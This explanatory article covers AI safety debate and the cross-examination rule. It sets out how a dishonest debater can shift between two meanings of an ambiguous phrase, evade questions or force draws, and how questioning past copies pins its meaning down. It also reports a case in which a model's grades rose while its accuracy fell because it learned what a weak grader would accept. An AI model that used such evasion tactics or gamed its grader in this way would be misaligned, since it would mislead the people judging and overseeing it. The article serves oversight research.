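# Cross-examination in AI safety debate: questioning past copies of an opponent

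## How debate is meant to supervise AI systems

AI safety debate is a proposed way of training AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, and therefore hard to reward correctly. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed this game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two years later, *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, added a rule called cross-examination, meant to fix a weakness in the original game. It lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy hasn't seen what came afterwards, so it can't tailor its answer to how the argument has gone.

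Developers train modern AI systems partly by having a person or a program score their answers, then making high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well when a program can do the scoring, as with code that has to pass a set of tests, but much valuable work can't be scored by a program. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent's finished paper rests on many small choices. The agent may, for instance, have computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and then written up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to catch that by reading the finished paper.

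If the supervisor can't check the work, the score measures how good the work looks. Barnes and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how convincing their answers seem to a layperson, which is likely to produce lazy and incorrect physics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), they trained a language model on competition-style maths problems and had a weaker model grade the solutions without an answer key. The grades kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned what the grader would accept. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, because a wrong rejection only withholds a reward, while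 a wrong acceptance reinforces flawed reasoning.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues approached it by sorting tasks according to what a human supervisor can do. For some tasks, the human can demonstrate the right behaviour. For others, the human can't perform the task but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. For a third group, the human can do neither, because the answer may have a flaw too subtle to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and debate lets this exchange continue.

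### The game

The 2018 rules are short.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. (The two answers may be the same.)
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

One model can play both sides, much as Go programs learned by playing against themselves. In the debate version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge's verdict eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the first debater, it received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The debaters' opposing interests matter because the trainer has no independent test of honesty, so it can't simply reward both for behaving honestly, and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent pair of lies.

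Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the surest way to win is to tell the truth and argue for it well. They treat the claim as empirical, and it could hold for some judges and questions but not others. The intuition is that a false conclusion needs something false to support it, and the opponent has to expose only one such falsehood. The term "honest debater" refers to the one who truthfully defends the correct answer, and "dishonest debater" to the one who defends a wrong answer by any means available.

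To expose a weak point to a judge who can't follow the whole argument, the debaters pick one disputed sub-claim, argue about that alone, and repeat until the dispute is small enough to judge. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this process, called recursion, with the number of primes up to 20. The correct count is 8, but suppose the dishonest debater claims 9. It has to support the claim by splitting the range, so it says there are 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The second count is right but the first is one too high, so the honest debater objects to the first, and the debate continues on that half. The dishonest debater then claims there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10, and the honest debater objects to the second count. The judge now has to check only the five numbers from 6 to 10. Only 7 is prime, so the dishonest debater loses the entire debate.

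Each round of debate halves the range in dispute, so a disagreement over how many primes there are below a trillion narrows to a single number in about forty rounds. In each round, the judge checks only that the counts for the two halves add up to the claimed total. Counting the primes up to 20 doesn't require a debate, but the same method works for ranges too large to count directly.

The judge in this example never examines the undisputed halves. Beth Barnes explained the reasoning using a tree in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. The conclusion is the root, supporting claims branch off it, and a debate follows one path down to a leaf. If the opponent was looking for a flawed leaf and the one it chose is sound, the judge has some evidence about the whole tree.

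That inference depends on how well the opponent looks for flaws. Barnes told Filan that a single transcript gives no particular reason to believe the winner unless the other side was raising the criticisms that mattered. The verdicts serve as a training signal. Over many debates, they should push the model towards answers it can defend against a strong critic, which, according to debate's central claim, are the correct ones. Irving and colleagues note that once the trained system is in use, it can stop after step 2, when it gives its opening answer, and skip the rest of the debate.

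### Four classes of problem

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve, to find out how hard a question debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*³. As a rough guide, programs that run in polynomial time are feasible to use, while those that need exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, are impractical. For a question 100 symbols long, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

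Four classes of yes-or-no problem matter for debate.

| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can solve it in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Does this number have a divisor between 2 and *m*? (The divisor is the proof.) |
| PSPACE | A program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in this game of Go, given a limit on the number of moves? |
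| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a program can check in exponential time | Can tiles with given matching rules cover a floor 2ⁿ tiles wide and 2ⁿ tiles long? |

Each class contains those above it. PSPACE is larger than it may look because a program can reuse memory but not time. The University of Washington's *Lecture 27* illustrates this with a program that tries every possible solution one after another in the same small space. NEXP is provably larger than NP, but whether it is larger than PSPACE is still open, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* mentions heuristic arguments that all these classes differ. This matters for cross-examination because its theoretical appeal is that it takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

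### Why debate reaches PSPACE

A judge who answers questions unaided can solve problems in P. If an AI system supplies a solution *x* and the judge only checks it, the pair can solve problems in NP, where the answer is "yes" when *there exists* an *x* that the judge accepts. If a second system can reply, the first system wins only if there exists an *x* such that, *for all* replies *y*, the judge still accepts. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all".

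A formula with alternating quantifiers of this kind defines a two-player game. For example, ∀x ∃y (x or y), where each letter stands for true or false, means that for every x there exists a y such that at least one of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the players Verifier and Falsifier. Falsifier chooses the "for all" letters, Verifier chooses the "there exists" letters, and Verifier wins if the statement in brackets comes out true. In this example, Falsifier picks x, but Verifier can always win by making y true, so the formula is true. In ∀x ∃y ∀z ((x or y) and z), Falsifier moves last and can always win by making z false, so the formula is false. In general, a formula is true exactly when Verifier has a winning strategy.

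The theorem follows almost at once. By a standard result, any problem in PSPACE has an equivalent formula with a polynomial number of alternations, so that the answer to a question *q* is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1,

where H is a check that runs in polynomial time. Make H the judge. The debater who answered "yes" chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and the debater who answered "no" chooses the rest. If the true answer is "yes", the first of them has a winning strategy, and if it is "no", the second does. With best play on both sides the correct answer wins, and the judge has run one cheap check at the end.

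The standard result relies on a recursion much like the one with the primes. A program with a polynomial amount of memory can be in at most exponentially many different states, so if it ever stops, it stops within an exponential number of steps. Suppose a debater claims that such a program ends in "yes". The debater writes down what the memory holds halfway through the run. If the claim is false, at least one half of the run contains an error. The opponent picks that half, the first debater writes down the memory at its midpoint, and they repeat the process. A polynomial number of halvings cuts an exponentially long run down to a single step, which the judge can check. This requires each state to be short enough for a debater to write out in full and for the judge to read.

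The same requirement limits which problems debate can solve. Someone with unlimited time but little memory could work out which side wins under best play by going through the possible debates one at a time, backing up from each ending to try the next alternative. They would need to remember only the current debate and who wins from each point along it. Barnes and colleagues conclude that this kind of search solves any such game in roughly as much memory as the transcript takes up, and that the transcript can't be longer than the judge can read. So if the judge runs in polynomial time, any problem that debate can solve is in PSPACE.

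That argument assumes no data is hidden, so both players always see the full position. The University of Washington slides state this condition for board games. A past copy of a debater doesn't see the full position, which lets cross-examination go beyond PSPACE.

### Optimal play

The theorem describes optimal play, in which each debater uses the strategy that does best against the strongest opponent. It does not limit how much computation the debaters can use to find that strategy; as Li and colleagues note, the 2018 protocol works for computationally unbounded debaters. Even in the prime-counting example, the honest debater has to know which half is wrong, and this is hard if the range is large enough.

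Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They need nearly optimal play to be nearly honest, with debaters who sometimes miss an argument but don't try to mislead, and they describe their hope for this as "far from a solid argument". Nobody knows in advance whether training will get close to optimal play, either. In OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and Amodei point to the success of self-play in Go and other games but concede that they have no theoretical guarantee for debate. Go also illustrates the risk. A novice can learn something about who opened well by counting the final score of a game between two masters, but would learn very little about the opening from the score of a game between two beginners.

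In the 2018 paper's one experiment, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits that two debaters could see and the judge, an image classifier, could not. The debaters took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, six in all, and chose them by brute search instead of learning, which gave near optimal play. With six random pixels, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the dishonest one had to name its false digit before the first pixel, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The honest debater's win rate dropped to 74.4% in a second version, where the dishonest debater named nothing in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. Making the dishonest debater commit to one digit therefore accounted for about half of the improvement over random pixels.

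## How a dishonest debater avoids being pinned down

A debater can more easily change what it claims to have meant when it argues in ordinary language than when it names a digit, since a debater that has said 5 can't claim at the end to have meant 3. OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team ran into this problem in the second half of 2019. Its main researchers, Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, had people play both debaters and looked for rules under which the honest one would reliably win. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) had argued for such experiments that February. Researchers were often testing safety methods on simple tasks such as video games, but some problems might appear only when people discuss realistic questions in ordinary language. Having people stand in for the AI systems let researchers look for those problems early.

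### Physics puzzles and lay judges

In each debate, two people who understood a physics question argued about it before a judge who didn't. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for a good grasp of concepts and little calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and melting doesn't change the weight.)

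Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full and the judge could see only in short quotations. They settled on physics partly because it made judges deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, debaters reliably got right, and no single insight could settle. A question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, was unsuitable because the honest debater had no argument to make. Videos show what a slinky does, but the team couldn't find a convincing explanation of why.

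At first the debates had almost no structure. The debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had no help and judges who read a single explanation, which might support either the correct answer or a wrong one.

The team soon gave up this plan because the workers tended to rush, even when the team screened for smart ones, and couldn't question the debaters. The team then brought in very smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. Barnes and colleagues concluded that honesty needed a systematic advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't demonstrate. Their new target was for judges to identify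 the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. A few debates can show that a set of rules falls well short of that target, so the team could revise the rules quickly.

Barnes still defended this approach six years later, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes a newer form of debate. Barnes argued that an experiment designed to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. The 2019 approach produced examples and impressions instead of published win rates, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The lack of win rates is a good reason to be cautious about any claim that a particular format succeeded. It matters less for claims that a format failed, because a single dishonest strategy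 that keeps winning is enough to show that the format doesn't work.

Crowd workers eventually returned as judges. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a screening test that accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The test selected careful readers who would still find the debates hard. When Barnes publicly invited outsiders to play the dishonest debater in 2020, the screened judges had five minutes to decide the final round.

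### Evasion in free text

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to steer the argument towards the flaw. In free text, nothing forced the dishonest debater to follow. It could ignore a question, and the judge would struggle to track which objections still needed an answer. It could also pretend to misunderstand, or complain that the question was too vague. Each side often repeated its most compelling point in slightly different words, and the debate did not narrow to a single disputed point.

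One exchange about an iceberg combined several of these tactics. The honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked, "What do you mean by the density varying?", offered one possible meaning, and then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. The honest debater now had to define its term and answer a new question, while its own question was still unanswered. A judge who doesn't know the physics could easily mistake this for an honest attempt to be precise.

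Barnes told Filan that the problem is more fundamental than how well the judge reads. If two physicists each tell a layperson that the other has made a mistake, the layperson may not be able to tell which accusation to pursue, even after reading both very closely. The debaters know which mistake is real, so the rules need to use their knowledge instead of leaving the judge to guess.

The dishonest debater could also gain an advantage by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making claims that were each true but led, within this framework, to the wrong answer. This left the honest debater with no false claim to point to. The honest debater also spent the debate criticising its opponent's framework instead of presenting its own, which Barnes and colleagues found seemed to go worse than building its own case. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had a related concern because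 attacking and defending aren't equally easy in competitive policy debate.

### A tighter format

The team responded with a format in which each debater presents a case and attacks the other's, and neither moves first. Each round concerns one disputed claim.

1. Both debaters argue at the same time. Each writes two to four supporting claims. These claims and the position they support can take up 250 characters in total, or about forty words.
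2. Both write objections, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its argument. If it concedes one, that objection becomes part of its argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides who won the last round. The winner of that round wins the whole debate.

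A debater now has to concede or challenge an objection instead of ignoring it. If a misleading framework consists entirely of true claims, the honest debater can object to how those claims fit together. The judge can concentrate on the last round and use the earlier ones only for context.

The rules didn't specify who picks the objection in step 4, so the team let the dishonest debater pick, to be conservative. Choosing between the two debaters at random also had a problem, because the dishonest one could return to the same question whenever it got the choice, and the debate might never end. Barnes and Christiano solved this by deducting a small part of a debater's score when it chooses. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater regains the lost points when it reaches the real flaw it is heading for, while a dishonest debater searching a sound argument keeps losing points without finding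 a flaw.

The dishonest debater now had to answer for its claims, but it could still wait until it heard the objection to choose what they had meant. The tighter format made this problem more visible. When debaters take one small claim out of an argument, they lose the surrounding text that helped to show what it meant, and 250 characters is not enough to define an unfamiliar concept precisely.

### One claim with two readings

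Barnes and colleagues describe the tactic with a short argument for a false conclusion, Y:

- X is true.
- X implies Y.
- Therefore, Y is true.

If X has one fixed meaning, at least one of the first two lines must be false, and the honest debater can attack that line. But suppose X has two reasonable readings: X₁, which is true but doesn't imply Y, and X₂, which implies Y but is false. The dishonest debater can say it meant X₁ if the honest debater disputes that X is true, or X₂ if the honest debater disputes that X implies Y. It can defend whichever line is attacked, and because the debate follows only one line, it never has to defend both.

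In terms of the quantifiers from the PSPACE proof, the argument is sound only if there *exists* one reading of X that survives *all* challenges. The dishonest debater shows only that for *all* challenges, there *exists* a reading that survives. Because it chooses the reading after seeing the challenge, it can win with a bad argument.

Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, which is named after a kind of medieval castle. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the comparison in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). The castle's owner lives in the bailey, which is pleasant land but hard to defend, retreats under attack to the motte, a dank stone tower that is easy to defend, and comes back out when the attackers leave. Someone using the fallacy holds an exciting but false position, retreats to a dull but true one when challenged, and later returns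 to the exciting one. Here X₂ is the bailey and X₁ is the motte.

Shackel thinks exposing this manoeuvre is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, because people who know the doctrine can then see how it shifts between the two positions. A debate judge is less able to see this, because the judge doesn't know the subject and concentrates on one small part of the argument, where the dishonest debater may be using a single reading consistently.

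### The iceberg's displacement

The tactic appeared in a debate about an iceberg that floats in a tub of water and contains a large air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

An example with made-up numbers shows why the argument fails. Suppose the tub is full to the brim and the iceberg contains 900 grams of ice and a 200-cubic-centimetre bubble, entirely below the waterline. The weight of the air is negligible, so the iceberg displaces 900 grams of water, which is 900 cubic centimetres. That volume consists of 200 cubic centimetres of air and 700 of ice. When the air escapes and water fills the cavity, the iceberg sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of ice are below the waterline. The total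 displacement hasn't changed, so no water spills.

| What "the iceberg's displacement" means | Before the air escapes | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice below the waterline (X₁) | 700 cm³ | 900 cm³ | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Ice and air below the waterline (X₂) | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | No | Yes |

The argument works only if the answer is "yes" in both of the last two columns, and neither reading meets that condition. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater talks about the ice alone and correctly says that more ice is now under water. If the honest debater denies that the water would spill, the dishonest debater talks about the ice and air together and correctly says that an increase in their combined displacement would cause a spill.

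### Why the obvious remedies fail

The honest debater could ask which reading its opponent means before choosing what to attack. This would work if there were only two readings. If the opponent answered "just the ice", the honest debater could attack the step from displacement to spilling, and if it answered "the ice and the air", the honest debater could attack the claim that displacement increases.

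Real phrases often have more readings than that, and Barnes and colleagues list several for this one. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the volume of ice under water or the volume of water the ice's weight pushes aside. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the downward force the iceberg exerts, which differ slightly because air also buoys the iceberg up. "Displacement" could include displaced air as well as water. Each answer to a clarifying question adds text and may itself contain ambiguous words, and the other concepts in the argument need clarifying too. If pinning down X takes more text than the judge can read, at least two readings will always remain, and the dishonest debater can use whichever suits it.

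The honest debater could instead let its opponent choose a reading and then explain to the judge that the meaning has shifted. In the iceberg debate, it would have to point out that the top-level argument relied on an increase in the total water displaced, whereas the opponent is now defending only an increase in the water displaced by the ice. Barnes and colleagues' suggested wording for this takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance for objections in a round, and it addresses only one shift in one phrase. To check it, the judge has to go back to an earlier round, compare two uses of the phrase, and understand why the difference matters. Barnes and colleagues report that such explanations might work sometimes but didn't seem to work reliably. They expected worse results with harder subjects, since volume and displacement are fairly easy for a judge to understand.

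Making ambiguous arguments lose automatically would save the judge work, but the honest debater would lose too, because they are also writing about unfamiliar concepts in 250 characters and will inevitably write ambiguous sentences. The dishonest debater could then stop arguing about physics and look for loose wording in a correct argument.

The team found a simple fix for ambiguity in the puzzles themselves. Barnes and Christiano describe a "question-definer", a person who knows no more physics than the judge and tells the debaters what the puzzle's wording means. This person sees the debaters' questions about the wording but not the debate, so the answers can't favour whichever side is under pressure. The question-definer can't resolve ambiguity in the debaters' own arguments, though, because an outsider can't know what a debater meant by "displacement".

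Barnes therefore wanted debaters to commit themselves in advance, and considered making them start by listing every claim they might need. They could then argue only by referring to claims on the list. Barnes told Filan that this was "really intractable". A debate can go in too many directions for anyone to list everything they might need to say, especially when an opponent is looking for a question that the list doesn't cover.

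## How a past copy of a debater is questioned

Barnes told Christiano about the failed list of commitments, and Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that didn't have the later knowledge. Barnes, who told Filan the idea was mostly someone else's, saw at once that it would work. A debater doesn't have to list every commitment in advance if the opponent can go back later and ask for the one it needs.

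### The rules

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to the format with 250-character arguments. A debater can use it in place of an argument of its own.

1. The debater picks a piece of earlier text to ask about: a claim, an objection, or an answer from a previous cross-examination.
2. It writes a question of at most 200 characters.
3. The system that runs the debate makes a copy of whoever wrote that text, in the state its author was in just after writing it.
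4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. The questioner can ask the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten. The copies that answer can't communicate with each other.
6. The questioner chooses one answer to show the judge. The question and answer go into the transcript where the questioner's argument would have gone, along with the name of the debater it questioned.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so a debater can ask many questions while the judge reads only the exchange the debater quotes. Ordinary requests for clarification didn't have this advantage.

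Under these rules, only the debaters can question copies. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later gave a formal definition that lets the judge question copies too. They also point out that making a copy of a language model can be as simple as removing messages from the text it receives.

### Why the answer can't depend on later rounds

Suppose a debater uses an ambiguous phrase in round 1, and by round 4 the debate has narrowed to a small part of its argument. If the opponent then asks what the phrase meant, the debater can pick whichever meaning now helps it. So the opponent instead asks a copy of the debater from round 1. As far as the copy can tell, the debate is still in round 1 and someone has just asked what the phrase means.

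This is a counterfactual branch, a continuation of the debate that didn't happen. In the real debate, the opponent challenged a claim after round 1 and the two sides argued about it. The copy's answer shows what the debater would have said if the opponent had stopped to ask about the phrase.

The copy's answer can depend on the debate up to the end of round 1, the question, and any randomness in how the copy chooses its answer. It can't depend on rounds 2 to 4, because the copy never receives them. If the opponent had attacked a different claim after round 1, the copy would have received the same text and the probability of each answer would have been the same, so the debater can no longer change what it meant in round 1 to suit the attack.

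The wording of the question could still reveal to the copy how the debate continued, as in "Why do you deny in round 4 that the total volume matters?" The opponent needs wording that it could equally have used after any other attack, such as "Does this phrase include the air?"

Barnes told Filan that the team used this procedure to define meaning. A statement means whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it, even if nobody ever asks.

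The definition works less well when the author's meaning depends on something the author doesn't know. A commenter on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues passed on a suggestion from the researcher Scott Garrabrant for getting an open-ended answer out of a yes-or-no debate. The person asks whether they should eat for dinner whatever the debater thinks they should eat. The team replied that a copy of the person asking couldn't say whether this means "Should I eat potatoes tonight?", because that person doesn't know what the debater would recommend. The copy could say whether the two questions would be equivalent if the debater recommended potatoes. The team was fairly comfortable defining the debaters' own words this way, but less sure about the human's original question.

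### What the dishonest debater can do

The dishonest debater may argue from X to Y when one reading of X is true and another implies Y, but no reading is both true and enough to imply Y. The honest debater asks a question that distinguishes the readings. In the iceberg debate, it would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air, or only the ice. The dishonest debater then has three options.

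A past copy of the dishonest debater can give the same meaning for an ambiguous term X every time it is asked. That fixes the meaning of X, and the honest debater challenges whichever line of the argument is false under that meaning. If the dishonest debater later tries to use the other meaning, the honest debater quotes the copy's answer.

A dishonest debater can give different answers at different times so that some might suit the attack. But its past copies have no information about the attack and can't coordinate. The honest debater repeats the question until a copy's answer contradicts the reading the opponent is now using. It needs to quote only that answer, because the judge can already see the opponent's current reading.

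Or it can refuse to commit itself. The honest debater then quotes the refusal if its opponent later relies on the point.

The dishonest debater now has to choose an interpretation before it knows the challenge, so it needs one that holds up against every challenge, as a sound argument does.

Barnes and colleagues conclude that cross-examination in effect commits a debater to its whole argument at the start, as the list was meant to do, but the debater writes out only the parts its opponent asks about. Debaters can also use it to make each other take a position on particular claims before the main debate begins. If both accept a claim, the judge can treat it as true.

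An exposed contradiction is so damaging because the team instructs the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. A debater caught lying should therefore lose, however good the rest of its case is. Looking for evidence of a lie is often much easier than weighing two arguments about unfamiliar physics. The assumption will sometimes be false, but the team argues that this doesn't affect optimal play. If a judge who makes this assumption prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the best strategy is to be honest.

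Training is less straightforward, because early in training both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues worried that such a judge might reward a debater for being completely honest but not for being less dishonest, which would leave the model no gradual route to honesty. A reader suggested that cross-examination might provide one, because if many debates end when one side catches the other in a lie, the more blatant liar will usually be caught first. The reader added that this depends on judges penalising lies about minor points, since a debater who is caught will start to argue that the point is irrelevant.

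The dishonest debater can also question copies of the honest one. Another reader asked whether an honest debater might seem to contradict itself when a symbol legitimately changes value, as when x is 2 in one step and 4 in another because the argument has squared it. The reader thought the context would probably prevent this, and a copy does have the context, since it has just written the text. A greater risk is that the questioner can choose which answer to present. If an honest copy answers clearly nine times and clumsily once, the dishonest debater can show the judge only the clumsy answer.

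### Evasive answers

Barnes and colleagues thought a dishonest strategy might still defeat cross-examination, and that it would probably involve "some amount of evasion and inconsistency". For example, a copy asked whether it agrees that some claim C is true might reply that C is badly framed, so it wouldn't be right to call it true or false. That answer doesn't reveal which part of the argument is wrong, and it's too vague to contradict anything. They respond that a debater can't advance an argument without making specific claims. If the dishonest debater goes on to use C, the honest debater can show the judge that the copy wouldn't endorse it.

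The same trick worked in the free-text debates, but cross-examination makes it harder. The copy replies to the opponent outside the main debate, so the dishonest debater can't use the reply to change the subject. The honest debater can reword its question to address the complaint and ask again without using the judge's time. It can also question the evasive answer itself, since the rules allow questions about earlier answers, or ask the copy to answer in unambiguous terms.

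Even so, no rule removes C from the debate after a copy refuses to endorse it. The judge has to decide whether the refusal was evasive, and sometimes refusing is the honest response. Barnes gave Filan the classic example of "The king of France is bald". France has no king, so neither "true" nor "false" seems quite right. Barnes and Christiano describe how the team later dealt with such cases by having judges compare two answers to a question instead of ruling on whether a claim is true. An honest debater can then give a qualified answer without being penalised, but a dishonest one can also present its evasion as a careful qualification.

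The judge also has to recognise C when it comes back. A debater that wouldn't endorse C may later rely on a paraphrase of it, and the honest debater then has to explain that the two mean the same thing. Judges couldn't reliably follow explanations of this kind in the iceberg debate. The honest debater can ask a copy about the paraphrase as well, but the dishonest debater can keep producing new ones. If the answers are consistent, the honest debater has a fixed claim to argue against, and if they contradict each other, it can point to the contradiction. If they are evasive, the honest debater still depends on the judge's skill as a reader, and the scheme is weakest here. Barnes and colleagues describe their general argument as "hand-wavy".

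They also worried that cross-examination might give the dishonest debater new ways to cause delay and confusion until the debate ends in a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a game that always ends in a draw can't be used for training.

### How many primes are between 5 and 10?

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with the prime-counting debate, in which the dishonest debater claims there are 9 primes up to 20 instead of 8. The dispute has narrowed to the lower half of the range, where the dishonest debater claims 5 primes instead of 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7).

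To support its claim of 5, the dishonest debater has to split the range again. This time it says there are 3 primes up to 5, which is true, and 2 primes "between 5 and 10" instead of "from 6 to 10". The new phrase is vaguer because it has four possible meanings, depending on whether it includes 5 and whether it includes 10.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Numbers included | Primes | Is "2 primes" true? | Do the two ranges cover 1 to 10 exactly once? |
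|---|---|---|---|---|
| >5 and ≤10 | 6 to 10 | 7 | No | Yes |
| ≥5 and ≤10 | 5 to 10 | 5, 7 | Yes | No, both include 5 |
| >5 and <10 | 6 to 9 | 7 | No | No, 10 is missing |
| ≥5 and <10 | 5 to 9 | 5, 7 | Yes | No, both include 5, and 10 is missing |

The dishonest debater needs "yes" in both of the last two columns, and no meaning provides it. (Leaving out 10 does no harm, since 10 isn't prime, so what matters is whether the phrase includes 5.)

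Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means and tells it to answer using the signs <, > and =, which leave little room for evasion. The copy answers that the phrase means >5 and ≤10. With this definition the two ranges fit together, but the second count is wrong, so the honest debater objects that there is only one prime between 5 and 10.

This objection becomes the subject of the next round. The dishonest debater would now benefit from including 5, but the honest debater has quoted the definition beside its objection. No objections remain, so the judge decides the round by reading the definition and checking the numbers from 6 to 10. The judge finds only 7, so the honest debater wins the round and therefore the debate.

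If the copy had answered ≥5 and ≤10, the count of 2 would have been correct, and the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead. The first range contains 2, 3 and 5, and the second contains 5 and 7. Because 5 is in both ranges, there are only four different primes.

It matters whether the honest debater asks what the phrase means before challenging the count. Suppose the honest debater had challenged the count first, and the dishonest debater had replied that the two primes are 5 and 7. The honest debater then questions the copy from the previous round. If one of the ten answers excludes 5, the honest debater can quote it and win. But if all ten include 5, the honest debater has challenged a true claim, and the debate has already moved past the real error, which is in the addition.

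So the honest debater must either ask before choosing a line of attack or already know what the answer would be. Barnes and colleagues assume that it knows, because both debaters are copies of one model. The honest debater can predict the dishonest debater's answer if that answer would be consistent, or how often each answer would come up if it wouldn't.

A reader of the writeup doubted this. Two copies of the same person racing to solve separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own puzzle and learn little about the other's, and two debaters might likewise concentrate on their own positions. The reply was that the debaters could share activations, the intermediate results a model computes as it processes a text, as well as the fixed weights it has learned. One shared model would then do the thinking for both sides. According to the reply, details of this kind were fairly uncertain,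 but less so than whether anything like debate would work at all.

This example has only one doubtful phrase, so the honest debater could have asked its opponent about it directly and quoted the reply, without a past copy. Past copies are more useful when an argument contains more doubtful phrases than anyone can clear up beforehand. The honest debater then chooses its line of attack by predicting what its opponent would say each phrase means. If the opponent changes the meaning of a phrase several rounds later, the honest debater asks the past copy about it and shows the judge the answer.

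### People in place of copies

Barnes and colleagues were testing their rules on people, who can't be restored to an earlier state, so they proposed two games meant to give human debaters the same incentives.

One method is good-faith backtracking, where the debaters replay part of the debate if an answer surprises one of them. Suppose Alice questions Bob about something he wrote in round 2, and his answer isn't what she expected. She may suspect that he has adapted it to the later debate. They go back to round 2, Bob confirms how he will answer, and they continue from there. Alice can now make different moves because she knows what Bob meant. If a debate ends without any backtracking, each debater has correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use. This has the same effect as both committing to those answers at the start.

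Backtracking works only if the players cooperate. A player who expected to lose could keep sending the debate back to stop it from finishing. The team acknowledges that the game could take exponentially long, though it can end quickly if both players respect the spirit of the rules. The players also have to explain their intentions well enough that they don't keep surprising each other. Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano advised human debaters to tell each other as fully as they could in advance how they meant to answer questions.

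Barnes and colleagues considered it acceptable to ask a dishonest debater for good faith because this cooperation only makes up for the lack of real copies, which an AI system would have. When publicly recruiting people to play the dishonest debater, Barnes similarly asked for players who would be adversarial within the debates but cooperative in working out the rules for the tests.

The other proposal relies less on good faith and uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners, Anna and Ben, wait outside. Alice and Bob can write unlimited notes about what they mean, which both of them can read but the judge can't. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer to the later debate, she can challenge it.

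1. Ben comes in and reads the debate and the notes, but only up to the point that Alice's question is about. He then answers the question.
2. Anna reads the whole debate so far, then sees Bob's answer and Ben's answer without being told whose is whose.
3. Anna guesses which answer is Ben's. If she guesses correctly, she and Alice win the debate.

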